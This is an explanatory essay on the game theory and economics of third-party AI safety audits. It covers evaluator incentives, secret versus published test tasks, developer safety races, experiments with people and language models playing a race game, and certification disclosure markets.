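Once the developer is careful, working lowers the evaluator's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. The evaluator would therefore rather not work, even if it promised to, and wanting repeat business could give it another reason to be lenient. A developer that foresees this will ignore the promise, and both sides will return to the hidden-effort equilibrium.

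If the developer only partly trusts the evaluator, the evaluator must promise more work to deter it. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator will keep its word, and otherwise expects no work. If the evaluator promises to work on 40% of audits, the developer expects work on only 20%, which is too little to deter it. The evaluator would have to promise more than 50%.

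Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides whether an inspection takes place, with a probability that others can verify. An AI evaluator could similarly use a public source of random numbers to choose its audits. This would show that the choice was fair, but not that the testers had thought hard.

A second organisation could review the evaluator's records. Coasting saves the evaluator 1 per audit, so if the reviewer examines one audit in ten and always recognises coasting, the evaluator will keep its promise as long as it loses more than 10 each time it is caught. Hiring testers on fixed salaries may also help, because the evaluator then saves little by leaving them idle.

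### How much an auditor should announce

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a hospital that must decide which of its employees' visits to patient records to check. It has enough staff to check only one of several targets, so it commits to a probability of checking each target and to a punishment for violations. An employee then picks the most attractive target. The hospital does better with this commitment than in any equilibrium without it, and the scheme still works if employees learn the probabilities.

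In this model, fear of heavy fines can also make staff less productive, so the harshest policy is not always the best. Heavy penalties could cause a different problem in AI audits. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer that expects such penalties can decline the audit or narrow the access it grants.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models applicants who can either earn a credential or fake one. In its example, earning the credential lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.6, faking a statement of assets lowers it by 0.2, and being caught instead of accepted lowers it by 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. With a 40% chance, faking lowers it by 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Applicants stop cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the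 loss from being caught is at least as large as the gain from cheating.

Developers may differ greatly in how much they lose if caught. In our game, a developer that would lose only 10 is deterred only if the evaluator works at least 50% of the time, so a commitment to work 26% of the time would not deter it. If the loss were below 5, even constant effort would not be enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when applicants differ in this way, the best single rate of auditing often leaves some of them cheating, because deterring the last few would take more auditing than it is worth. Some carelessness among developers therefore does not prove that the evaluator's commitment has failed.

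Auditing can also be too intense when it sometimes accuses honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that society does best with just enough auditing to deter cheating. An organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with milder penalties.

A separate risk of announcing which topics an audit will cover is that the developer may neglect the others. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses an auditor that sees only statistics about different harms, blurred with random noise to protect individuals' privacy. The auditor announces how precisely it will measure each harm and how it will divide its follow-up work among them. The developer then puts most of its repair effort where the auditor will see most.

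The worked example has three harms, each of size 1, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor treats them equally, the developer reduces each to about 0.84. The auditor then moves 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of its measurement precision to the first harm. The developer reduces that harm to 0.69 and lets the others rise to 0.95. Total harm, weighted by importance, falls by about 5%, although the unweighted total rises by about 3%.

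Burnat and Davidson measure success by a score that gives more weight to harms the auditor sees poorly. In simulations, an auditor that anticipated the developer's response improved this score by 20–44% over equal treatment when some harms mattered more than others, and by 5–14% when all mattered equally. The simulated developer knew the announced plan and always responded in its own best interest. Burnat and Davidson leave open whether real developers behave this way.

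### Developers who improve only what they expect to be tested

An evaluator can announce how much it will test without revealing which tests it will use. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, examines why keeping the tests secret can help.

In the model, society cares about many tasks, some more than others, and wants the highest weighted average score. The evaluator and the developer each know only some of these tasks, but the developer may know more because it has private tests. The evaluator first announces how it will select tasks and compute a score. The developer then trains the AI model that maximises its expected score, and the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the result.

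If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks that omits some important ones, it cannot guarantee the best outcome for society, because the developer gains nothing by improving on the omitted tasks. If the evaluator instead secretly draws one task at random, the developer trains for every task it thinks might come up. These can include tasks the evaluator does not know about, if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

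Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society from this secret draw is at most

4*B* × TV

where *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. TV (total variation distance) is the share of weight one would have to move to turn the developer's beliefs about the test into society's priorities. If *B* is 1 and the developer misplaces 5% of the weight, society's average score is at most 0.2 below the best possible. At 25% the limit reaches 1, which rules nothing out.

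The argument depends on the developer's uncertainty about what the evaluator knows. If past reports show that an evaluator has never tested for a certain danger and has no staff who could, choosing its effort at random and in secret gives the developer no reason to work on that danger. Hiring specialists in a new area might improve the developer's behaviour before those specialists run any tests.

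Secrecy also becomes less effective as the developer sees more tasks. A score from one task is very noisy. Drawing *k* tasks per round reduces the variance roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, but it also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. After *t* rounds, the developer has seen *kt* tasks. If there are *N* tasks in total and the developer's beliefs initially match society's priorities, the loss is at most 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 tasks, four draws per round and *B* = 1, this limit is about 0.04 after one round and 0.8 after 25. The evaluator can slow or reverse the decline by using incident reports and users' complaints to find neglected tasks and add them to its draws.

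Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and build a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which used four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

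When the evaluator published its test, society's score stayed below the best possible, no matter how many of the 90 tasks the test included. When the evaluator drew tasks in secret, a developer that knew about all the skills and had sampled enough tasks came close to the best possible score. Over 200 rounds, society's total loss was below about 0.09 in the most favourable settings and above 7.8 in the least favourable, where the evaluator used many tasks per round and rarely corrected its blind spots. Truong and colleagues note that many benchmarks operate this way by default.

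They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which performed less well. When the evaluator corrected its blind spots slowly, the formula gave about 10 tasks, but the best number in the simulation was 3. With faster correction, the formula gave about 12 and the best number was 34, although a wide range of numbers did almost as well.

The simulated developer followed the behaviour that the theory assumes, so the experiment tests the theory's logic and does not show how companies behave. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play some of the strategic actors in a simulated AI market. Switching from public to private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few.

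Keeping a test current may be the harder part in practice. According to Truong and colleagues, the benchmark suite HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year. They also acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to check, so keeping the questions secret can obscure the evaluator's effort. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing its hours, staffing and number of tests immediately, and releasing old questions once it has replaced them.

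### Telling hidden effort from committed effort

An analyst first needs to establish when the developer learned how hard the evaluator would work. The evaluator's effort can deter carelessness only if the developer knows about it while there is still time to be careful. An evaluator hired only a week or two before release comes too late to influence months of training, but it may still influence the final checks.

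The analyst should then ask whether either side could reduce the effort without consequences. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider commitment a reasonable assumption where an institution fixes or discloses its checking policy, as with published audit criteria or compulsory supervision of exams. A law that set a minimum testing period could make the assumption reasonable for AI too. A voluntary agreement is weaker. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio one day less than agreed.

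A developer that hosts the tests can often gauge an evaluator's effort by counting its queries, while customers see only the final report. Over several audits, the developer may learn that this evaluator always works hard and become more careful, even without a formal commitment. Customers who cannot see that evidence will still place little value on a pass.

An analyst cannot tell from a low catch rate alone whether the evaluator is working hard. In the hidden-effort equilibrium, the evaluator catches carelessness in 5% of audits. A fully committed evaluator catches none because the developer is always careful, and an evaluator that always coasts also catches none. To distinguish the last two, the analyst needs evidence of effort, such as test logs or an independent repeat of some of the tests.

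Many audits combine visible and hidden effort. Suppose every audit in our example includes routine tests that detect carelessness 10% of the time, and the evaluator can still pay 1 for hidden work that raises the detection rate to 80%. The hidden work then adds only 70 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the evaluator only if the developer is careless more often. The developer is careless 29% of the time, compared with 25% without the routine tests. But if the routine tests alone detected carelessness more than 20% of the time, the expected penalty would exceed the saving of 4 and the developer would always be careful. A legislator who requires a minimum set of tests may therefore see no benefit until the tests pass this threshold, which will be harder to reach if developers learn to prepare for them.

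## When developers see the evaluator's effort before they act

An evaluator that commits to working hard can make a developer careful, but it then finds nothing to report, so someone has to pay it for deterring the developer. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how a government could pay for this deterrence when it cannot tell good evaluators from bad ones.

The model is set in a regulatory market, an idea Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government sets safety targets and licenses private evaluators, and every developer must hire one. Evaluators move first, choosing to be strong or weak. A strong evaluator pays for the tools and staff needed to examine the newest models, and in the main example it detects unsafe work 60% of the time. A weak evaluator saves the money and detects no unsafe work. Developers see which kind they have before deciding how to work. A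 developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional (safe only when its evaluator is strong).

### The race between developers

Developers in this model are tempted to be unsafe because they are racing each other. The race comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which two developers compete for a prize, *B*. A safe developer needs *W* rounds of work to finish. An unsafe one works *s* times as fast but risks a disaster in which it loses everything. It avoids disaster with probability *p*.

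Han and colleagues average each developer's payoff over the rounds of the race. If we ignore the cost of safety and any profits along the way, the averages are as follows.

| | Each developer's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both safe | *B*/2*W* |
| Both unsafe | *psB*/2*W* |
| One safe, one unsafe | 0 for the safe one, *psB*/*W* for the unsafe one |

The two developers do better if both work safely than if both work unsafely when *B*/2*W* > *psB*/2*W*, or *p* < 1/*s*. A developer's own preference can differ. Safe work gives it *B*/2*W* if its rival is safe and 0 if its rival is unsafe, while unsafe work gives it *psB*/*W* and *psB*/2*W* in the same two cases. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, it compares the sums and prefers safe work when *B*/2*W* > 3*psB*/2*W*, or *p* < 1/(3*s*). Game theorists call the preferred choice in this comparison risk-dominant, and it tends to spread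 when players copy whoever is doing well. Bova and colleagues print both inequalities the wrong way round, but the original thresholds in Han and colleagues match this derivation.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the pair does better working safely when the risk of disaster is above 33%, but safe work is risk-dominant only when the risk is above 78%. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone. The main example in Bova and colleagues falls in this zone, with a disaster risk of 60% (*p* = 0.4, which is between 1/4.5 = 0.22 and 1/1.5 = 0.67).

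In the example, *B*/*W* is 100 and safety lowers a developer's payoff by 1 per round. If the evaluator catches a developer, the developer must slow to half the safe speed, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. A strong evaluator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer gets 60 on average if it escapes detection and a third of 100 if it is caught, so its average payoff is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 44.

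| Developer's payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evaluators, safe work | 49 | −1 |
| Weak evaluators, unsafe work | 60 | 30 |
| Strong evaluators, safe work | 49 | 39 |
| Strong evaluators, unsafe work | 44 | 25 |

Under weak evaluators, unsafe work pays more whatever the rival does, so both developers end up with 30 although both could have had 49. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Under strong evaluators, safe work pays more whatever the rival does. (The formulas in Bova and colleagues leave the speed advantage out of one cell, where Han and colleagues include it. Without it, the 60 would be 40 and the 44 would be 36, but the same behaviour would be risk-dominant under each kind of evaluator.)

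The dilemma depends on the model's assumption that a safe developer gets nothing from a race against an unsafe one, even if disaster ruins the rival. That is reasonable if a disaster would turn the public against the whole industry. If the safe developer could instead finish the race after a disaster and collect the prize, it would earn 0.6 × 100 − 1 = 59 under weak evaluators, compared with 30 from unsafe work. At least one developer would then choose to be safe without any audit.

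The thresholds also assume a short race for a large prize. Han and colleagues find a different problem in very long races, where profits along the way matter more than the prize. With their main parameter values and no monitoring, developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk passes 25%. But unsafe work gives developers a higher average payoff until the risk reaches 50%, so between 25% and 50% they are more cautious than is best for them as a group.

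More competitors make the short race worse. With five developers and the same speed advantage, safe work is risk-dominant only when the risk of disaster is above 94%, while the threshold above which it serves their joint interest stays at 33%.

### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

Without government money, a strong evaluator in the example loses 1 for each developer it examines, and a weak one breaks even. A flat payment to every evaluator would leave that gap unchanged. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two payments that depend on what is discovered.

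A bounty incentive pays an evaluator an amount *g* only when it catches unsafe conduct. A vigilant incentive pays *g* to every evaluator, but the government takes the money back if the evaluator missed unsafe conduct. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), calls bounties "adversarial incentives". The table gives the evaluator's payoff under each scheme when *g* is 1.2.

| Developers are | Bounty, strong evaluator | Bounty, weak evaluator | Vigilant, strong evaluator | Vigilant, weak evaluator |
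|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | *g* − 1 = 0.2 | *g* = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.6*g* − 1 = −0.28 | 0 | 0.36*g* − 1 = −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | *g* − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

The 0.36 is the detection rate squared, apparently because an evaluator keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both of the racing developers.

Developers move last, so backward induction starts with them. In the dilemma zone they are safe under a strong evaluator and unsafe under a weak one, so the conditional row applies. An evaluator that foresees this chooses to be weak, because under the bounty it gets −1 if it is strong and 0 if it is weak. A larger bounty would not help, because a strong evaluator has no violations to catch and so never collects it. If weak evaluators caught an occasional violation, a larger bounty would make being weak more attractive.

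Under the vigilant incentive, the evaluator compares *g* − 1 with 0, so it chooses to be strong if *g* is above 1. More generally, let *r*<sub>h</sub> and *r*<sub>l</sub> be the profits of strong and weak evaluators before any payment, and let *p*<sub>l</sub> be the weak evaluator's detection rate. Being strong is better when *r*<sub>h</sub> + *g* > *r*<sub>l</sub> + *g* × *p*<sub>l</sub>², which gives

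*g* > (*r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>l</sub>²)

If an evaluator's profit is −1 for strong work and 0 for weak work, and weak evaluators detect no unsafe work, the payment must exceed 1. If weak evaluators detected 30% of unsafe work, the payment would have to exceed 1/0.91, or about 1.10. Bova and colleagues use 1.2 so that evaluators learn faster. If strong work cost an evaluator an extra $1.5 million per developer, a payment of 1.2 would be $1.8 million, which the government would pay every time even though the evaluators would find nothing.

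Bova and colleagues also object that bounties might lead evaluators to invent or exaggerate violations, especially when real ones are rare, and might lead developers to see evaluators as enemies. They warn that a reputation system can work as a hidden bounty if it gives the most credit to evaluators that catch violations. The evaluator in the earlier inspection game had this incentive, because its reputation grew only when it caught carelessness.

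Ordinary bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, differ from a bounty incentive. According to the journal version, the company itself offers the reward and usually suffers no penalty beyond the cost of the repair. If a regulator began to punish developers for what bug hunters found, the programme could have the same problem as a bounty incentive.

### When evaluators and developers learn by imitation

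Backward induction assumes that everyone looks ahead. Bova and colleagues also test the incentives with evolutionary game theory, where players tend to copy those who are doing better. They simulate 50 evaluators and 50 developers. Each player occasionally compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer of its own type, and is more likely to copy the peer's strategy the larger the peer's advantage. If the peer's payoff is one standard deviation higher, the player copies it at least 90% of the time.

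Players also try a different strategy at random, but so rarely that it either dies out or spreads to their whole population before anyone tries another. Nearly all the time, then, the evaluators all use one strategy and the developers all use one of their own. With two evaluator strategies and three developer strategies, there are six such states. Bova and colleagues calculate how likely a strategy is to spread from one player to the whole population, and use these probabilities to find the share of time the system spends in each state.

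Under bounties, evaluators don't stay strong for long. When they are strong, developers work safely, which leaves no unsafe work to catch, so the evaluators become weak again. Developers then return to unsafe work, and the system rarely leaves this combination of weak evaluation and unsafe development.

Under vigilant payments, the most common outcome in the dilemma zone is strong evaluators with conditional developers, but it is not permanent. While every evaluator is strong, conditional and always-safe developers behave identically, so the population can drift from one to the other by chance. Once all developers are always safe, none would take advantage of a lapse, so the payment no longer keeps evaluators strong; a weak evaluator gets 1.2 and a strong one gets 0.2. Evaluators then become weak, and unsafe work returns. If the developers that bring it back are conditional, strong evaluators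 again earn more than weak ones and the cycle can restart.

The journal version also tests a mixture of the two incentives. Replacing 10% of the vigilant payment with a bounty does little damage, but replacing 20% destroys the market for strong evaluators. This follows from the payoff table. With a total of 1.2, a 10% bounty leaves a vigilant payment of 1.08, which is above the required 1, while a 20% bounty leaves only 0.96. By the same arithmetic, if a government raised the total to 1.5, a 20% bounty would still leave a vigilant payment of 1.2. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against underpaying for vigilance than against including any bounty.

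The simulation results depend more on the assumption of 50 developers than on that of 50 evaluators. Cutting the evaluators to 10 made no difference. With only 10 developers, behaviour was noisier, fewer evaluators were strong in the dilemma zone, and auditing reduced risk less. Frontier AI has fewer than 10 leading developers, and they probably plan ahead more than they imitate, so the backward induction is a better guide to their behaviour than the simulated frequencies.

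### Over-regulation and direct government inspection

Strong evaluators can also make things worse in this model. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% instead of 60%. Under weak evaluators, two unsafe developers now get 60 each, compared with 49 if both are safe. Strong evaluators would catch and slow some unsafe developers without deterring them, which would cut the average payoff to 44. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation.

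A vigilant payment of 1.2 mostly avoids the problem. If developers will be unsafe whatever the evaluator does, a strong evaluator gets −0.57 and a weak one gets 0, so evaluators stop investing and the developers go back to 60. According to the payoff table, the payment would have to exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8, to keep evaluators strong even then, although the journal version reports the change at 2.

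Bova and colleagues compare this market with a government that inspects developers itself, at a constant 60% detection rate. The government does better in the dilemma zone, because its inspections never lapse and every developer is safe. Where the risk is low, it causes much more over-regulation than the market, because it keeps catching and slowing developers. They conclude that a market is better when nobody knows how large the risk is, because strong evaluators disappear where they cannot deter anyone.

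That conclusion depends on an inflexible government and a narrow measure of welfare. A government inspector could also do less when it learned that the risk was low. The basic model counts only the developers' payoffs, and in it a prize is worth 1.5 times as much if it arrives 1.5 times as fast. Bova and colleagues give an illustration for large language models in which the disaster risk is around 50% and unsafe work is about four times as fast. With that speed advantage, safe work is better for the developers only above a risk of 75%, so audits at a 50% risk count in the model as mostly over-regulation.

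Harm to outsiders can reverse the result. With a 20% risk, two unsafe developers get 120 in total, 22 more than two safe ones, so safe work is better for society if outsiders would otherwise lose more than 22 on average. In the earlier example of a release with a hidden flaw, outsiders bore nine times as much harm as the developer. The unsafe developers here lose an average of 15 each through disasters, or 30 in total, so at the same ratio outsiders would lose 270. Bova and colleagues agree that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once harm to outsiders is large enough. In their test case, that harm is 20% of the benefit of having the technology as early as possible.

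### If effort is hidden or the government misses violations

Vigilant payments work because developers can see how strong their evaluator is, even though the government cannot. It is plausible that developers can see this when they host the tests. If effort is hidden from developers too, they cannot base their behavior on it, and only the first two rows of the payoff table remain. A weak evaluator then gets 1.2 and a strong evaluator 0.2 if developers are safe, and they get 0 and −0.57 if developers are unsafe. Evaluators would therefore always choose to be weak, and a vigilant payment of 1.2 would achieve nothing.

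A bounty can work better in that case. If it is above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, an evaluator is better off being strong when developers are unsafe, and the two sides reach a mixed equilibrium like that of the inspection game. A vigilant payment would have to exceed 2.8 to have the same effect. A government choosing between the two should therefore first find out what developers know about their evaluator when they decide how carefully to work.

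Bova and colleagues also assume that the government eventually discovers all the unsafe work that evaluators miss. If it discovers only a fraction *m*, a weak evaluator that misses unsafe work keeps *g*(1 − *m*) on average, and a strong evaluator whose developers are safe gets *g* − 1. The strong evaluator does better only if *g* > 1/*m*.

| Share of missed violations the government discovers | Vigilant payment must exceed |
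|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 83% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 |

So the payment of 1.2 fails if the government discovers less than 83% of what evaluators miss. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government that monitors AI closely and understands the newest systems. A government that could find every violation before release would hardly need private evaluators, so vigilant payments are most useful when the government can work out what went wrong afterwards, for example from incident reports. By then the evaluator may have spent the money, so the government would need a way to recover it, such as holding back part of each payment for a few years.

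Fines for evaluators could make up for a smaller payment. In the journal version's simulations, a large enough fine for failing to prevent a disaster eliminated weak evaluators except where the risk was lowest. But strong evaluators in the example also miss 40% of unsafe work, and they might leave the market if they expected to be fined for honest misses.

### If developers could choose their evaluator

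In the model, developers must hire an evaluator and cannot choose which one. The following illustration, which is not part of the published model, adds a voluntary choice to the race.

Each developer hires a strong or a weak evaluator before the race begins. A contract with a strong evaluator obliges the developer to work safely, while a developer with a weak evaluator can choose whether to do so. With a disaster risk of 60%, the payoffs are the same as in the race under weak evaluators. The payoff to the developer in the left-hand column is listed first.

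| | Rival hires strong | Rival hires weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Hires strong** | 49, 49 | −1, 60 |
| **Hires weak** | 60, −1 | 30, 30 |

Each developer does better with the weak evaluator whatever its rival does. Vigilant payments would not change this, because they reward an evaluator for being strong but give developers no reason to hire a strong one. A developer would choose the strong evaluator on its own only if that brought in more than 11 in trust revenue when its rival had also hired a strong evaluator, or more than 31 when its rival had not.

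Suppose the developers can sign an agreement that takes effect only if both sign. Each gets 49 if they both sign and 30 if either refuses, so both sign, and each would pay up to 19 more for the strong evaluator. A developer that refuses to be the only one audited may therefore sincerely support a rule that binds everyone.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, argues that developers may also want severe penalties for failing a safety audit if nothing less would make their rivals work safely. In our race, a guaranteed penalty of more than 11 for unsafe work would make safe work the better choice against a safe rival, and a penalty of more than 31 would make it the better choice even against an unsafe one. Both developers would then get 49 and neither would be penalized, so both would be better off than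 with no penalty.

The same summary compares three ways for an outside body to promote safety. It could subsidise safety research, subsidise all the spending of developers whose plans an auditor certifies as safe enough, or penalise developers that fail certification. The two certification methods can produce more safety for less money. The subsidy has to depend on how safe the developer will be after receiving it, because a developer that was already relatively safe might otherwise spend the money on speed.

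Mutual agreements have three weaknesses:

- **Confidence.** If developers believe that the risk of disaster is only 20%, they expect 60 each from an unsafe race and 49 each from a safe one, so they would reject even an agreement that bound their rivals. With the costs in this example, they would sign only if they thought the risk was above about 35%.
- **Outsiders.** A developer that stays out of the agreement can win the race against everyone who signed. This is the reason Han and colleagues give for the wider dilemma zone in races with more competitors.
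- **Weak evaluators in disguise.** Each signatory would like to hire a weak evaluator and call it strong, so the agreement needs some way to check the evaluators' work.

Evaluators can help agreements hold by making violations easier to detect. Bova and colleagues suggest that private evaluators could enforce voluntary safety agreements as well as government targets. They cite an earlier model by Han and colleagues in which such agreements increased safety without over-regulation, provided violators could expect punishment. But developers who negotiate with each other have no reason to count harm to outsiders, so the agreement they prefer may be too weak for everyone else.

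### How people behave in an AI race

The race model predicts that developers will respond to the risk of disaster and to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested both predictions with people recruited online.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a technology company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development,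 multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development as follows.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. According to their theoretical analysis of the same game, behavior should change sharply between those levels, because starting safe and then copying the rival becomes the only equilibrium strategy at 90%. People's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict unsafe play either.

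People in the 10% group were less safe than the others, but this comparison is weaker. The researchers added the group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival's last choice was unsafe. The effect was smaller in a second analysis that accounted for differences between pairs in their overall level of unsafe play, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the association may therefore come from these differences rather than from reactions to a rival.

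The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is more fragile. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe (*p* = 0.048). In a simpler analysis that did not separate cases by previous moves, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often, but this result was not significant. The researchers planned none of these analyses of rivals' moves and race position in advance.

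The experiment gives some support to mutual commitments as a source of audit demand, since people who respond to a rival's unsafe choices may also respond to proof that the rival is safe. It gives less support to the idea that a developer switches from unsafe to safe work once the risk passes a threshold. It does not test Bova and colleagues' main prediction, because the game had no evaluators. Participants also risked only a few pounds of their winnings and could not harm anyone outside the race.

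### How language models behave in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race. The table shows the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds, based on 60 records of play per model and 340 from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
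| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

Pham and colleagues sorted the records by 11 common patterns. People used all 11, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them, even though its average was the closest to people's. The models also reacted to different things. The rival's previous move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move.

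The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented a company whose executive had a particular attitude to risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore get almost any level of safety by choosing the model and the prompt.

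It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Larger models may do much better.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. The theory predicts more unsafe play as competitors join. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition. The results are therefore of little use in forecasting whether another frontier developer would make a mutual audit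 agreement harder to sustain.

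## What customers and investors learn from a certificate

Trust revenue (the extra sales an audit brings in) depends on what customers and investors conclude when they see a certificate and when they don't, though the developer's calculation has so far treated it as a fixed number. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call customers and investors the certificate's audience. The audience can't check some qualities for itself, however long it uses the product, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its model before release.

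### Why silence can count against a developer

The economists Hotz and Xiao credit Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with the argument that companies have strong incentives to reveal their quality voluntarily. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, customers pay what they expect a model to be worth, and truthful certificates are free. If nobody certified, customers would pay every developer 50, so each developer above 50 would gain by certifying. The developers that stayed silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would certify too, then those above 12.5, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It ends when only the worst developer is silent and customers treat silence as proof of the worst quality.

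Now suppose a certificate costs 10. If every developer above some threshold *t* certifies, the uncertified ones average *t*/2, and customers pay them that amount. A developer exactly at the threshold gets *t* − 10 if it certifies and *t*/2 if it doesn't. These are equal at *t* = 20, so every developer above 20 certifies and the uncertified ones average 10.

A disclosure cost does not always prevent full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure is possible exactly when every company, after paying the cost, would still get at least the price of the worst quality. In our example, developers worth less than 10 fail this test. If the worst developer were worth 0 and all the others at least 10, the same cost would not stop the unravelling.

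Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result if some developers have no result to disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) explains that investors cannot tell these companies from those hiding bad news, so they value both groups at the same average. If certificates are again free but half of developers have no audit results, the silent group averages about 41, and any developer with a result below that hides it. Frontier evaluators employ only dozens of people, so a developer can plausibly say that nobody was available to examine its model.

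### When few customers can read the certificate

Unravelling also requires customers who understand the certificate. Suppose only a share *f* of them do, and the rest pay every developer the same price. By certifying, the developer at the threshold then earns an extra *t*/2 from customers who understand the certificate and nothing extra from the rest, or *ft*/2 on average. If the certificate still costs 10, the threshold is *t* = 20/*f*.

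| Customers who can read the certificate | Developers certify if their quality is above | Share that certifies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 80% |
| Half | 40 | 60% |
| A quarter | 80 | 20% |
| A fifth | 100 | None |

Halving the cost of a certificate has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the number of readers. An evaluator with few readers could therefore win back developers by charging less or by writing more clearly, though a lower fee does little if most of the cost is delay and staff time.

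Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, show that voluntary disclosure may fail if too few customers understand it. In that case, mandatory disclosure helps the customers who understand it, makes no difference to the others and harms the seller. They therefore expect mandatory disclosure in markets where product information is hard to understand, which describes frontier AI well.

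### How a market can get stuck with less reliable models

In these examples, each developer's quality was fixed. In *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), two developers each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality model. The high-quality model makes fewer errors, which makes it worth *v* more to each user, but it is slower, which lowers its value by ℓ. It also costs *c* more per user to run and requires a fixed investment *F*. A developer with the high-quality model can buy an amount *x* of truthful certification at a cost of *kx*²/2. The share of users who understand the difference in quality is λ₀ + ρ*x*, where λ₀ is the share who understand it without certification and ρ is the increase in that share per unit of certification. The two developers then set prices.

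If one developer offers the better model and the other doesn't, the better one's profit before the fixed investment is

(3*t* + (λ₀ + ρ*x*)*v* − ℓ − *c*)² / 18*t* − *kx*²/2

where *t* now measures how strongly users prefer the provider they are used to. If both offer the same quality, each gets *t*/2 before any fixed investment.

Three thresholds for *F* determine the outcome. *F*<sub>H</sub> is the most a developer would invest to be the only one with a better model. *F*<sub>L</sub> is the most it would invest to keep up with a rival that already has one. *F*<sub>W</sub> is what a single better model is worth to society. The market is in a low-quality trap if *F* is above both *F*<sub>H</sub> and *F*<sub>L</sub> but below *F*<sub>W</sub>. Both developers then choose low quality, although society would be better off if one of them improved its model.

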